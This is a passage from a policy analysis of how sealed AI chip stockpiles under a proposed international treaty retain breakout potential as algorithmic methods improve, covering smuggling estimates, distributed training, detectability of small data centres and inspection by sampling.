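| Sales stop | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The seven-year figures in the first two rows are not credible forecasts. Under the second row, the world's stock of AI computing power would be nearly 700 times as large after seven years. Even if chips did about ten times as much work per watt by then, the stock would need about 65 times as much electrical power. The chips counted in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* would draw over 10 GW, around twice New York City's average consumption. A stock needing 65 times as much would draw more than 600 GW, before cooling and other overheads.

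Money is another limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year, almost 1 per cent of the world's output, and Epoch AI sees no guarantee that it will keep growing rapidly after 2026. If spending levelled off, each year's purchases would still add more computing power than the last because chips would keep improving, and the sealed share would fall between the second and third rows.

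### How Nvidia's Ampere chips lost their share

The best historical example is Ampere, the Nvidia generation that includes the A100. Epoch AI estimates that Ampere chips supplied 87 per cent of the computing power of all installed Nvidia data-centre GPUs in late 2022 and 21 per cent two years later, although their combined speed rose slightly. The table gives speeds in units of 10^20 FLOP/s, using 16-bit arithmetic.

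| Last quarter of | Ampere | Hopper | All Nvidia data-centre GPUs | Ampere's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7.4 | 0 | 8.5 | 87% |
| 2023 | 8.8 | 4.6 | 14.2 | 62% |
| 2024 | 8.2 | 30 | 39 | 21% |

Volta, the generation before Ampere, also fell as a share of the total computing power of Nvidia chips, from 96 per cent at the start of 2020 to 2 per cent at the end of 2024. Both generations fell to about half of that total roughly four years after they first appeared.

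Ampere chips are an imperfect example of a sealed stock because Nvidia kept selling A100s through 2023. If a treaty had frozen the stock of Ampere chips at its late-2022 level and the rest of the market had grown as it did, they would have made up about 19 per cent of the total two years later.

Epoch AI estimated the number of these GPUs from its dataset of large AI clusters, which covers 10 to 20 per cent of existing capacity according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). It multiplied the number of GPUs of each type that entered service by an estimated price, which it assumed fell 30 per cent a year from launch. It compared the total with the roughly 80 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue that it attributed to AI chips, allowing three months between a sale and first use. The known clusters accounted for about a fifth of the spending, so Epoch AI scaled up every type of GPU in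 proportion. It then multiplied the numbers by each chip's 16-bit speed and subtracted the GPUs that it assumed had failed.

The scaling step is the weakest part. If companies publicise their newest clusters more than their old ones, the method understates Ampere's share. The failure step probably understates it too. Epoch AI assumed an average chip life of five years, a midpoint between figures from Titan and from Llama 3's training. Both figures count faults a chip can survive, and Epoch AI concedes that they are lower bounds on chip life. Some of Ampere's apparent decline in 2024 may come from the five-year assumption. The assumption hardly affects the growth rate, since total Nvidia capacity grew 2.3 times a year with an average life of either three or nine years.

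Other evidence suggests that Ampere's share fell further. Epoch AI's later count of chip sales implies that Nvidia sold only a little more than half as much Ampere capacity after the start of 2022 as the older series suggests. The older series also leaves out Google's TPUs, which Epoch AI thought might supply as much computing power as all of Nvidia's chips, so Ampere's share of the world total was smaller than its share of Nvidia's total. The 21 per cent figure is uncertain, but Hopper's sales were so large that no plausible correction would reverse the fall.

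### When a small share makes a breakout less dangerous

Suppose a government wants to break out to get ahead of its rivals. It has 100,000 H100s, enough for a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 23 days. Its rivals have 16 times as much computing power, roughly the ratio after three years in the second row of the table of sealed shares. The rivals could finish the same run in a day and a half. They could take three weeks to notice the breakout and still finish first, if their own chips were ready to train.

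Their advantage would continue after training, because the number of copies of a model that a government can run also depends on its computing power. If some AI systems were attacking computer networks and others were defending them, having 16 times as many defenders would help a good deal. It would help less if the attacker needed to find only one weakness, and very little if the model's main use was to help design a biological weapon.

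The dilution argument, that a stockpile soon becomes too small to matter, is strongest if the standard for a dangerous model rises with the world's computing power. In the breakout formula, C would then grow each year while the stored chips stayed the same. If C grew 2.5 times a year, the 23-day run would take 58 days on chips stored for one year, nearly five months on chips stored for two, and about a year on chips stored for three.

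But the draft treaty's ceiling is meant to stop this standard from rising, and it applies to every country, however many chips it has. While the agreement holds, rivals with 16 times as many chips are not allowed to train a model 16 times as large. Their extra chips would help them respond to a breakout, but responding with a large training run would also break the agreement. Scher and colleagues fear that nobody could control a superintelligent system, so for them a rival's faster run would only add a second source of danger. This is why they count unmonitored chips in absolute numbers.

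If the danger is that any actor might build a model of a certain capability, the stock's share of world computing power is irrelevant. The 100,000 chips need 23 days whether they make up a tenth of that power or a thousandth. A government that broke out might still fear punishment, but punishment depends on detection and on its rivals' willingness to act, and more chips elsewhere would not do much to improve either.

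A shrinking share can make a breakout more likely. A government that expected its sealed chips to fall from 38 per cent of the world's computing power to 6 per cent within two years would gain the most by using them early. Countries would face this incentive if they joined an agreement while others stayed outside and kept buying chips.

### Who controls the new chips

The table of sealed shares assumes that chip production continues and that people are allowed to use the new chips. An agreement would change both, so its rule for new chips largely determines how far the sealed share falls.

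If chip production remains unrestricted, the stored chips' share of world computing power keeps shrinking at full speed, but this offers little protection. After three years of sales growing 2.5-fold a year, there would be 325 million newer, unsealed H100-equivalents alongside the 20 million sealed ones. A government that wanted a forbidden model would use the newer chips instead of the stored ones.

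If production halts, as in the "Chip Production Moratorium" that Barnett et al. describe, the sealed share stops shrinking and might even rise, because chips in use wear out faster than chips in storage. Suppose half the world's stock is sealed and loses 1 per cent of its chips a year, while the other half stays in use and loses 5 per cent. After seven years, the sealed chips would make up 57 per cent of the working stock.

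Under the draft treaty, new chips go to monitored sites, and the ban on research into faster chips would remove much of the growth in computing power. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* found that the performance of the leading systems had grown because the number of chips and the performance of each chip both rose 1.6-fold a year. If the world's stock grew in the same way but the ban stopped chips from improving, a sealed stock would still be 24 per cent of the total after three years, compared with 6 per cent when sales grow 2.5 times a year. The treaty's cap on production would further slow the decline in this share. If half of all chips were sealed and the monitored half grew by 10 per cent a year, the sealed chips would make up 43 per cent of the total after three years and 34 per cent after seven.

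Under monitored production, the stored chips' share can fall while breakout capacity grows. If the 325 million newer H100-equivalents all stood in monitored sites, the sealed stock would be 6 per cent of the total, but the computing power that governments could turn to forbidden training would have grown 17-fold. The monitored chips would also be easier to use, because they would already have power, cooling, staff and current software. A government that expelled the inspectors would therefore have less reassembly to do than one that opened a warehouse, unless the agreement also kept the monitored chips off fast networks.

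Inspectors would find the new chips in fairly few places. According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. By September 2026, the 86 sites in Epoch AI's *AI data centers* held an estimated 44 per cent of the world total, an average of half a per cent each. Having fewer sites makes inspection cheaper, but one government could also gain a great deal by seizing a single site. All five companies are American, which gives the United States more power over the monitored stock than any other party to an agreement.

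The largest data centres are also growing quickly. Epoch AI found that the record for computing power at a single site had doubled every seven months since August 2024, when the largest held about 80,000 H100-equivalents. Colossus 2 holds about 19 times as much. The takeover of one such site could remove more latent capacity from an agreement's control than years of theft from warehouses.

### What 3 per cent of the world's stock can do

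Smuggling to China gives some idea of how much computing power a small share of the world's stock can represent. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had nonetheless delivered 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly a third of China's.

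Epoch AI estimated the figure in two ways. The first starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents went missing or left their legal supply chains. In the largest case, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware through a front company. Epoch AI discounted these allegations for error, then adjusted for undiscovered smuggling by assuming that investigators had caught about a quarter of the total, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second estimate, it multiplied the number of vendors in China's grey market by the number of chips a typical vendor sells, which gave 700,000.

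Both routes depend heavily on guesses. The plausible detection rate runs from 10 to 80 per cent, and many of the allegations have not been tested in court. But two earlier estimates by other researchers are consistent with Epoch AI's range. Epoch AI also reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports.

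The 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents are about as many as xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had in total at the time. They also exceed the 400,000 or so that Epoch AI believes OpenAI was using at the end of 2024 for research, training and all its services. The largest known data centre in June 2025 had about 300,000, less than half the smuggled total.

The smuggled chips, however, are spread among many owners. One vendor told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time, and the buyers included many firms with no plan to train a large model. A government that wanted to use the chips together would first have to find them, take them from their owners and build a network for them. A sealed warehouse of chips with the same computing power would be far easier to use, because its owner would know where every chip was.

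Three per cent is also too small a share for inspectors to find by subtracting declared chips from estimated sales. Most of Epoch AI's sales estimates could be wrong by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. Even a perfect count of sales would not be enough, because delivered chips take time to install. Epoch AI calculated that, of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, 16 million were running if installation took three months and 12 million if it took six. The other 4 to 8 million were in transit, in storerooms or in unfinished halls, which is 6 to 12 times the smuggling estimate.

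Company records can narrow the search but leave gaps. According to press reports that Epoch AI cites, the Singapore cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equivalent to about 86,000 when it inspected the company's sites. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China.

If sales kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the smuggled chips would fall from 3 per cent of the world's computing power to 0.2 per cent by the end of 2028, though they would be as fast as before. A treaty that let inspectors stop guarding any stockpile below 1 per cent of the world total would therefore release large numbers of usable chips. At that growth rate, a stockpile of a million H100-equivalents, 5 per cent of the 2025 total, would fall below 1 per cent in less than two years. A limit set as a number of H100-equivalents would not loosen as the rest of the world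 bought more chips. The draft treaty's threshold for declaring a cluster is 16 H100-equivalents, which was less than a millionth of the world's stock at the end of 2025.

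## Why the same chips can train more capable models each year

A limit counted in H100-equivalents loosens as developers learn to train equally good models with fewer operations, though not as the world buys more chips. In the breakout formula, this progress lowers C, the computation needed to train a model of a given ability. A well-kept stockpile loses perhaps 1 per cent of its chips a year, while C falls by about two-thirds a year in the most widely used estimate and faster in newer ones.

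### How researchers measure algorithmic progress

OpenAI used about as much computation to train GPT-3 in 2020 as it did to train gpt-oss-20b, an open model from 2025. The newer model does substantially better on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam for language models, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. This kind of improvement is called algorithmic progress, though the term also covers better training data.

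Researchers define algorithmic progress with a curve that plots a model's ability against the computation used to train it. A better method shifts the curve, so that each level of ability needs less computation. If the computation needed falls to a third in a year, 100,000 chips can train a model that would have taken 300,000 a year earlier.

Researchers commonly estimate the size of the shift in two ways. The simpler is to pick a benchmark score, find the model that reached it with the least computation at each date, and draw a line through those models. The other is to use data from a large set of models to fit an equation relating ability, computation and release date. The data for both methods are poor because companies often keep their training computation secret and most benchmarks become too easy within a year or two.

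### Estimates from 3 to 60 times a year

The usual figure of about 3 times a year comes from a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues. The study covers models from 2012 to 2023 and only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large body of text. Scher and colleagues use this figure in the draft treaty. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites two similar figures. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year, and Gundlach and colleagues estimated about 3 times a year from the falling price of using open models.

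In December 2025, two new analyses gave higher numbers. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, placed 179 models on a single scale of ability by combining 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

ability = k × ln(F) + b

where F is the training computation in FLOP, k is how much ability rises with computation, and b is the quality of the methods. To find k, they compared larger and smaller versions of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each Llama family share the same training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the computation needed for a fixed ability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

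The result depends heavily on k, which comes from only twelve models. Llama 2 gives a k of 0.20 and a 4-fold annual fall, while Llama 3.1 gives a k of 0.12 and a 20-fold annual fall. Ho and colleagues put the full range at 1-fold to 50-fold and are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 figure, though they found no good reason to leave it out.

The same equation estimates that models trained on the same chips, with computation held constant, would gain about 0.3 units of ability a year. The leading models gained 0.55 units a year, but their developers also kept adding chips. GPT-4 and GPT-5 are 1.05 units apart, a gain that better methods alone, at 0.3 units a year, would produce in about three and a half years.

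The other analysis is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also produced the draft treaty. It estimates how quickly developers can match an ability that others have already reached, fitting a line for each of about a dozen levels on an index of benchmark scores. The median line shows the required computation falling 16-fold a year, and a weighted average gives 57-fold, which the title rounds up.

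The estimates of yearly progress in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* range from 2× to 30,000×, and readers objected that a method with such varied results cannot be reliable. The 30,000× figure comes from models released within seven months of each other, so extrapolating to a full year greatly magnifies small errors. One critic suspected that two inefficient models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, were driving the result, but a new calculation without them still gave an average of 44× and a median of 16×. The critic also thought that later models were more likely to have been tuned to the benchmarks, which would exaggerate the gains.

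That critic still thought 3 times a year was too low a rate for catching up to existing models. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train in 2025, and the critic expected somebody to match its score with about 3 × 10^23 FLOP by September 2026, though anything from 6 × 10^22 to 10^24 seemed plausible. On the central forecast, a model with the same score as one that the draft treaty would have prohibited in 2025 could be trained a year later with compute well under the treaty's ceiling.

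The last column of the table shows how long it would take, at each rate, for the computation needed to train a model to fall a hundredfold. A model that needed 10^24 FLOP, the draft treaty's ceiling, would then need 10^22, where monitoring begins.

| Estimate | What it covers | Yearly fall in computation | Range | Time for a hundredfold fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 3 times | | 4.2 years |
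| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models at the frontier of ability | 6 times | 1 to 50 | 2.6 years |
| Ho and colleagues (2025) | Models with the most efficient methods | 9 times | 3 to 40 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI's newsletter | All training, as a best guess | 10 times | 2 to 50 | 2.0 years |
| MIRI, median line | Matching an ability already reached | 16 times | | 1.7 years |
| MIRI, overall expectation | The same, for the year ahead | 20 times | 2 to 200 | 1.5 years |
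| MIRI, weighted average | The same, 2023 to 2025 | 57 times | | 1.1 years |

The estimates are not fully independent, because Anson Ho wrote the Epoch AI newsletter and led both studies that bear his name. He reports that published estimates for pre-training range from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. He also accepts an objection from the economist Parker Whitfill, who showed that the 2024 result could be far too high if the developers with the best methods tend to use less computation.

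The right rate for a stockpile depends on what its owner wants to build. The catch-up rate suits a government trying to copy an existing model, because it can train on that model's answers and knows the goal is achievable. The lower estimates are a better guide for a government trying to surpass every existing model, since it has neither advantage. The catch-up rate would also fade under a lasting halt, because nobody would be setting new records to catch up with.

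### How much of the gain reaches old chips

Most of these gains come as software or data, which the owner of old chips can copy. Ho thinks better data accounts for most of the recent progress. Developers used to train on raw text from the web, but now they filter it carefully and add material written by other models. They also use distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a large one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the original model's abilities with 3 per cent of the training computation. A chip sealed in 2026 could train on a data set prepared in 2033 as easily as on one prepared in 2026.

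Other gains grow with the size of the run. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI* summarises experiments in which most new methods gave small savings that were the same at every scale. Together they saved less than tenfold, under 10 per cent of the total improvement. Most of the total came from two changes whose benefits grow with scale, one of which was the move from an older design, the LSTM, to the transformer, on which today's language models are based. The transformer needed 6.3 times less computation than the LSTM in runs of 10^15 FLOP and 26 times less at 3 × 10^16. Extended to 10^23 FLOP, the trend implies a saving of over 20,000 times, though the experiments stopped five orders of magnitude short of that scale.

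If that pattern holds, new methods help the owner of a large stockpile much more than the owner of a few hundred chips, and some of the measured progress comes from bigger runs. Ho doubts that bigger runs explain all of the progress, because models improved over the past year without much growth in training computation.

Three kinds of improvement may reach old chips only in part:

- Training in 8-bit numbers raises P in the breakout formula and leaves C alone, and A100s cannot use it.
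- Mixture-of-experts models save computation by using only a part of the model for each word, but all of the parameters must still sit in memory. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion of them. At 16 bytes each, they would fill 17 eight-GPU servers of A100s or H100s, and the servers would have to exchange data constantly.
- Reasoning models reach higher scores by working through a problem at length before answering. This moves some of the cost from training to use, and old chips are relatively worse at running large models.

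DeepSeek-V3 shows how much good methods can get out of limited hardware. Its final training run took 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, a weaker version of the H100 that Nvidia made for export to China. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million GPU-hours on full H100s. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* credits the difference to DeepSeek's methods and finds that the most useful ones work best at scale. DeepSeek developed these methods for the chips it had, and the owner of a stockpile could do the same while its chips were sealed, provided it kept a few similar ones for experiments.

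### Training without a fast network

Some new methods directly weaken the effect of separating chips, because they reduce the traffic between them. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) distinguishes two uses of these methods that policy debates often confuse. Distributed training uses one developer's clusters, while decentralised training uses machines that many volunteers contribute. A government breaking an agreement would choose distributed training.

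In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026), Robi Rahman of MIRI used published experiments to simulate distributed training runs. He found that a developer could exceed every training limit in existing and proposed regulations using groups of hardware too small to trigger their monitoring rules. According to MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a run above 10^26 FLOP would need less than $4 billion of hardware. At the draft treaty's price of $500,000 for 16 H100s, that would buy fewer than 8,000 groups of 16. A real run over thousands of sites would face faults that a simulation can leave out.

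Distributed training would shorten reassembly time, R, because the owner of a stockpile would not need to rebuild a fast network across the whole cluster. It would also lower u, the share of peak speed achieved, because the chips would spend more time waiting or doing extra work to save bandwidth. The cost that would deter a private company matters much less to the owner, who has already paid for the chips. For a very large stockpile, where reassembly takes longer than training, the tradeoff is probably worthwhile.

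Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres partly because distributed training lets many small sites train a model together. A register of sealed chips would still show that some had gone missing, even if their new owner spread them across many sites.

### Running models that already exist

A government that broke the seals could gain from its chips by running existing models, without training anything. Running them does not require a fast network between servers, and the government could start with whichever servers came back online first.

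Barnett and colleagues point out that once developers have trained a dangerous model, rules on training matter less and governments must control who can run it. Scher and colleagues add that this control would require more invasive monitoring than their draft contains. They say the same applies to models that can do a substantial part of AI research, because such models could find more efficient methods that make up for limits on hardware.

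Limits on bandwidth would do little to prevent this use, because Scher and Thiergart's proposal deliberately lets text through, and research plans and computer code are text. One of the proposal's groups of 128 H100s could also run experiments, performing 10^22 FLOP in about 21 hours at half its peak 8-bit speed.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* describes how software progress could speed itself up. If AI systems did all the work of AI research, each improvement in methods would produce better or more numerous AI researchers, who would find the next improvement sooner. Powerful AI could follow very quickly without any new hardware. Whether progress would speed up or die out depends on how much extra progress each increase in research effort produces. Epoch AI's newsletter reports estimates of this return both above and below the level needed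 for progress to speed up. Some of them assumed progress of only 3 times a year, and a higher figure makes such acceleration more likely. But if the largest gains appear only in very large training runs, a shortage of chips would slow the process.

Even a mild version matters for a stockpile. The owner could use the first weeks after unsealing to search for better training methods with models, then begin the forbidden run with a lower C. The breakout formula treats C and the number of chips as independent, but in this case they would not be.

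### Why smaller sites are harder to find

As C falls, a smaller and less conspicuous group of chips can do forbidden work. Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: inspectors must stop the misuse of declared chips, keep newly made chips out of private hands, and find undeclared chips. They ask which task fails first as the required number of chips shrinks.

They expect the first two tasks to remain manageable. Inspectors can watch each declared chip or cut its power whatever the legal limit is, although this costs more as more people become able to break the agreement. New chips come from a handful of factories, which inspectors can monitor. Finding hidden chips is the first task to become unmanageable, because small sites look like ordinary buildings.

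Koopmanschap and Barten estimated where this happens by comparing the visible signs of sites of different sizes with those of other buildings. The last column of the table is a separate calculation of the time each site would need to reach the draft treaty's ceiling using H100s at half their peak 16-bit speed.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What an observer could see | Time for 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
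| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on an unusually small building | 2.3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and supermarkets | 23 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units | About 8 months |

Cooling equipment reveals the largest of these sites. Cooling towers are found at 43 per cent of American commercial buildings over about 18,500 square metres, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100-equivalents needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers looks odd beside a building that small. Joshua Clymer built a program that identifies data centres in satellite images. It found every site above 10 MW in its test sample and missed all four below that size.

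Electricity records help less. Researchers estimate that between 335 and 1,325 data centres worldwide draw more than 10 MW, and between 10,000 and 30,000 draw more than 0.1 MW. Factories, large hospitals and cryptocurrency mines also use power steadily around the clock. A government could keep its use out of the records by generating its own electricity.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that sites above roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents are mostly detectable if nobody tries to hide them, and that smaller sites are much harder to detect. They cannot rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They note that the 10,000 figure rests on a single piece of public research. Intelligence agencies may do better, and a more determined search might find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten do not cover consumer graphics cards or what governments would do after finding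 a violation.

By this measure, the draft treaty's ceiling is already too low for satellites to enforce. A site of 1,000 H100s, far smaller than Clymer's program could detect, can reach the ceiling in 23 days. Better methods would let the same site train a more dangerous model each year. If C fell tenfold, a model that now needs 10,000 chips for a month would need 1,000 chips for the same time.

Sealed chips are easier to monitor because inspectors know where they are. But each year an owner needs to divert fewer of them to train a model of a given capability. In a stockpile of 100,000 chips, about 1,000, or 1 per cent, might fail in a year of storage. An owner could report that many working chips as broken and send them to a hidden site. The draft treaty prevents this by counting broken chips until their destruction is certified, a rule that becomes more important as the number of chips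 needed falls.

### Whether a research ban could slow the methods

Scher and colleagues propose restricting the research that lowers C. They argue that if C falls threefold a year, the size of cluster that inspectors must watch shrinks at the same rate, until ordinary consumer computers become dangerous. They worry more about sudden jumps, which would give little warning. By the 2024 estimate, the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of average progress. They also fear that a different approach to AI might need far less computation from the start.

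The ban would have to cover work on data as well as algorithms, because much recent progress comes from filtering data and generating new text with existing models. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, accepts that a durable halt has to address data, computation and algorithms. Companies also prepare data for the specialised AI that the draft treaty would allow, so inspectors would have to judge what each data set was for.

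A ban would leave existing knowledge in place. The owner of a stockpile could apply every method known on the day the agreement took effect, including unpublished ones if it had access to a leading laboratory. Existing models could also continue to produce training data. So C would probably keep falling for a while as people combined and refined what they already had.

The limit on training would support the ban by preventing large experiments. If the most valuable methods can be shown to work only at scale, researchers who cannot run large tests will find fewer of them and be less sure that they work. But the limit would not prevent small experiments. The comparisons of the LSTM and the transformer used at most 10^18 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of the level at which the draft treaty begins monitoring. A single H100 could perform that many operations in about half an hour. Inspectors could not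 detect such work by monitoring chips, so the ban would depend mainly on monitoring people.

Monitoring AI researchers is conceivable because few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues think only thousands or tens of thousands do. In 2025 David Luan, then head of an AI research laboratory at Amazon, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of computation to build a frontier model. *Article IX* of the draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would let inspectors interview researchers, monitor where they work and live, and place auditors inside organisations whose projects are hard to tell apart from forbidden research. Each country would also need a secure way for researchers to report accidental forbidden discoveries.

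Cheating is also easier if it takes few experts. If 150 are enough, a government could hide them inside a military programme and control what they publish. Scher lists 28 possible ways to verify a ban, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but acknowledges that some are not ready for use and others may prove undesirable. MIRI singles out whistleblower protection as easy to introduce because it needs no new technology.

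Secret research would be easiest to notice when somebody used the results. Under the draft treaty, inspectors check that approved runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP use only methods from an agreed list. An unfamiliar technique in one of those runs would suggest that forbidden research had taken place, as would a released model that performed much better than its declared computation could explain. A careful government would avoid leaving either sign by saving its new methods for the breakout, when inspectors would learn of the research and the violation together.

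Even under a fairly successful ban, methods would improve much faster than stored chips fail. If the ban cut the yearly improvement from 3 times to 1.3 times, C would fall about sixfold in seven years, instead of about 2,200-fold. A well-kept stockpile would lose about 7 per cent of its chips over the same period. Chip losses would offset better methods only if the ban held progress to about 1 per cent a year.

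## Breakout time after years of storage under different agreements

Suppose a government seals 100,000 H100s, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic, and later breaks the seals to train a model that originally needed 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 500 times the draft treaty's limit. Suppose also that the rebuilt cluster reaches 40 per cent of its peak speed. Scher and colleagues call 50 per cent "realistic but optimistic", and a cluster just out of storage should do somewhat worse.

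On the day it was sealed, the cluster could perform 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations per second. The run would take 1.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 145 days, not counting reassembly. The cluster would pass the treaty's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in the first seven hours.

The examples below assume that 5 per cent of the chips fail each year. A rate of 0.5 to 3 per cent seems reasonable for chips in storage, so the higher rate favours the claim that stockpiles become harmless.

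### Three years in storage

After three years, about 86% of the chips (0.95^3) still work, or about 85,700. The training time then depends almost entirely on what changed outside the warehouse during those years.

| What happened in the three years | Computation the government needs | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| AI research stopped completely | 5 × 10^26 FLOP | 169 days |
| Methods improved 3 times a year | 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP | 6 days |
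| The largest training runs grew 5 times a year, and the government wants to match them | 6.3 × 10^28 FLOP | 58 years |

If research stops, the government waits 24 days longer than it would have at the start, entirely because some chips have died. If methods improve threefold each year, the same capability takes a 27th of the computation after three years, which far outweighs the loss of a seventh of the chips.

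The 58-year figure assumes the government is trying to catch up with its rivals. Better methods don't help, because the rivals use them too, so the government has to perform as many operations as they do. In fact it would never finish, because chips that fail at 5 per cent a year can do less than 20 years' worth of work at their current speed, however long they run. If the largest runs grew only fourfold a year, the figure would be 30 years, which is still more than the chips could do.

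A government in that position is too far behind to catch up, consistent with the dilution argument. But while an agreement holds, nobody may carry out such runs, so the relevant figures are 169 days and 6 days.

### When latent capacity shrinks

Let m be the factor by which better methods cut the required computation each year, and d the share of chips that fail each year. If the training time is 145 days at the start, then after t years it is

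145 / (m × (1 − d))^t days.

Training takes longer each year only if m × (1 − d) is less than 1, or equivalently if m is less than 1 / (1 − d). If d is 5 per cent, that limit is 1.053, so latent capacity measured against a fixed danger level shrinks only if methods improve by less than about 5 per cent a year.

Stored chips age far too slowly to offset improvements in methods. Cancelling out a threefold yearly improvement would require 67 per cent of the chips to fail every year, and a tenfold improvement would require 90 per cent. Even if a research ban held progress to a 1.3-fold improvement a year, 23 per cent would have to fail annually.

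The danger level might change. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, could raise it, so that only a more capable model would be dangerous. If methods improve by a factor of 3 each year, the stockpile would become less threatening if the danger level rose by more than a factor of 2.85 each year, measured by the computation needed to reach it with the original methods. Defences might improve that fast against some threats, but the people designing an agreement could hardly count on it.

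The next table follows the same stockpile for seven years. The last column gives how large a stockpile, counting dead chips, could do the original job in the original 145 days.

| Years in storage | Training time, research stopped | Training time, methods improve 3 times a year | Stored chips that could do the job in 145 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 145 days | 145 days | 100,000 |
| 1 | 152 days | 51 days | 35,100 |
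| 2 | 160 days | 18 days | 12,300 |
| 3 | 169 days | 6 days | 4,300 |
| 5 | 187 days | 18 hours | 530 |
| 7 | 207 days | 2 hours | 65 |

The figures in the bottom rows are rough. Nobody could spread a small training run efficiently over 70,000 chips, so a run calculated to take two hours would actually take longer or use fewer chips. Some of the gains from better methods also appear only in large runs, which would make the last column too low. Still, the estimates would have to be very far off for the stockpile to become safer with age.

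### Which input matters most

Starting from the six-day run after three years, changing one input at a time gives these results:

| Input | Range | Training time after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips lost each year | 0.5% to 9% | 5.4 to 7.1 days |
| Number format | 8-bit to 16-bit | 3.1 to 6.2 days |
| Share of peak speed achieved | 50% to 20% | 5.0 to 12.5 days |
| Number of chips sealed | 200,000 to 25,000 | 3.1 to 25 days |
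| Computation the model originally needed | 10^26 to 10^27 FLOP | 1.2 to 12.5 days |
| Yearly improvement in methods | 10 times to none | 4 hours to 169 days |

The chip failure rate affects breakout time least, even when its range extends to the most pessimistic reading of Llama 3's training. Varying the rate at which methods improve changes breakout time a thousandfold, because the improvement compounds every year and researchers disagree widely about how fast it is.

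The table leaves out the time needed for reassembly. A well-prepared owner with an intact data hall might need 10 days to get the chips running again, while an owner who saved no software and kept no staff might need 90. If the owner must build a new hall, a year seems a reasonable guess. These figures are assumptions, but plausible changes to them would not alter the pattern.

| | Prepared owner, hall intact | Unprepared owner, hall intact | New hall needed |
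|---|---|---|---|
| Day of sealing | 155 days | 235 days | 510 days |
| Three years on, research stopped | 179 days | 259 days | 534 days |
| Three years on, methods improve 3 times a year | 16 days | 96 days | 371 days |

When methods have improved, reassembly makes up 60 to 98 per cent of the breakout time. Doubling the number of chips would shorten the 16-day breakout to 13 days, while a ten-day cooling problem would lengthen it to 26. A government that wants to slow a breakout from a stockpile a few years old therefore gains more by targeting the hall than the chips.

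This is a weakness of the draft treaty's power-off rule, which lets the owner leave everything plugged in. Moving the chips to a plain warehouse and dismantling the hall could lengthen breakout time from two weeks to a year. Storing the network switches and cables in another country might delay breakout nearly as long for less money, much as the Iran deal separated centrifuges from their pipework. Distributed training would make this measure less effective, though the owner would still need power and cooling.

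### A few thousand missing chips

An owner who wants to avoid detection has no reason to restart the whole stockpile. After three years, about 4,300 of the 100,000 chips could finish the original job in 145 days, or 3,700 if the owner tested them and used only those that work. A site that size would draw roughly 4 to 6 MW, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to become much harder below about 10 MW. The satellite test they rely on is weak evidence about sites of this size, because the largest of the four sites it missed drew only 3.2 MW.

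Inspectors know how many sealed chips there should be, so they can check by sampling. The 4,300 chips would come out of about 540 of the stockpile's 12,500 servers. If inspectors opened 70 servers at random and tested the contents, they would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one that the owner had emptied or filled with dummies. After seven years, the owner would need only eight servers for the same job, and inspectors would have to open about 3,900 to have the same chance. Sealing every server at the beginning would work better. The International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 23,000 seals and over 1,400 surveillance cameras in place at nuclear facilities, so sealing 12,500 servers would not be unusual in scale.

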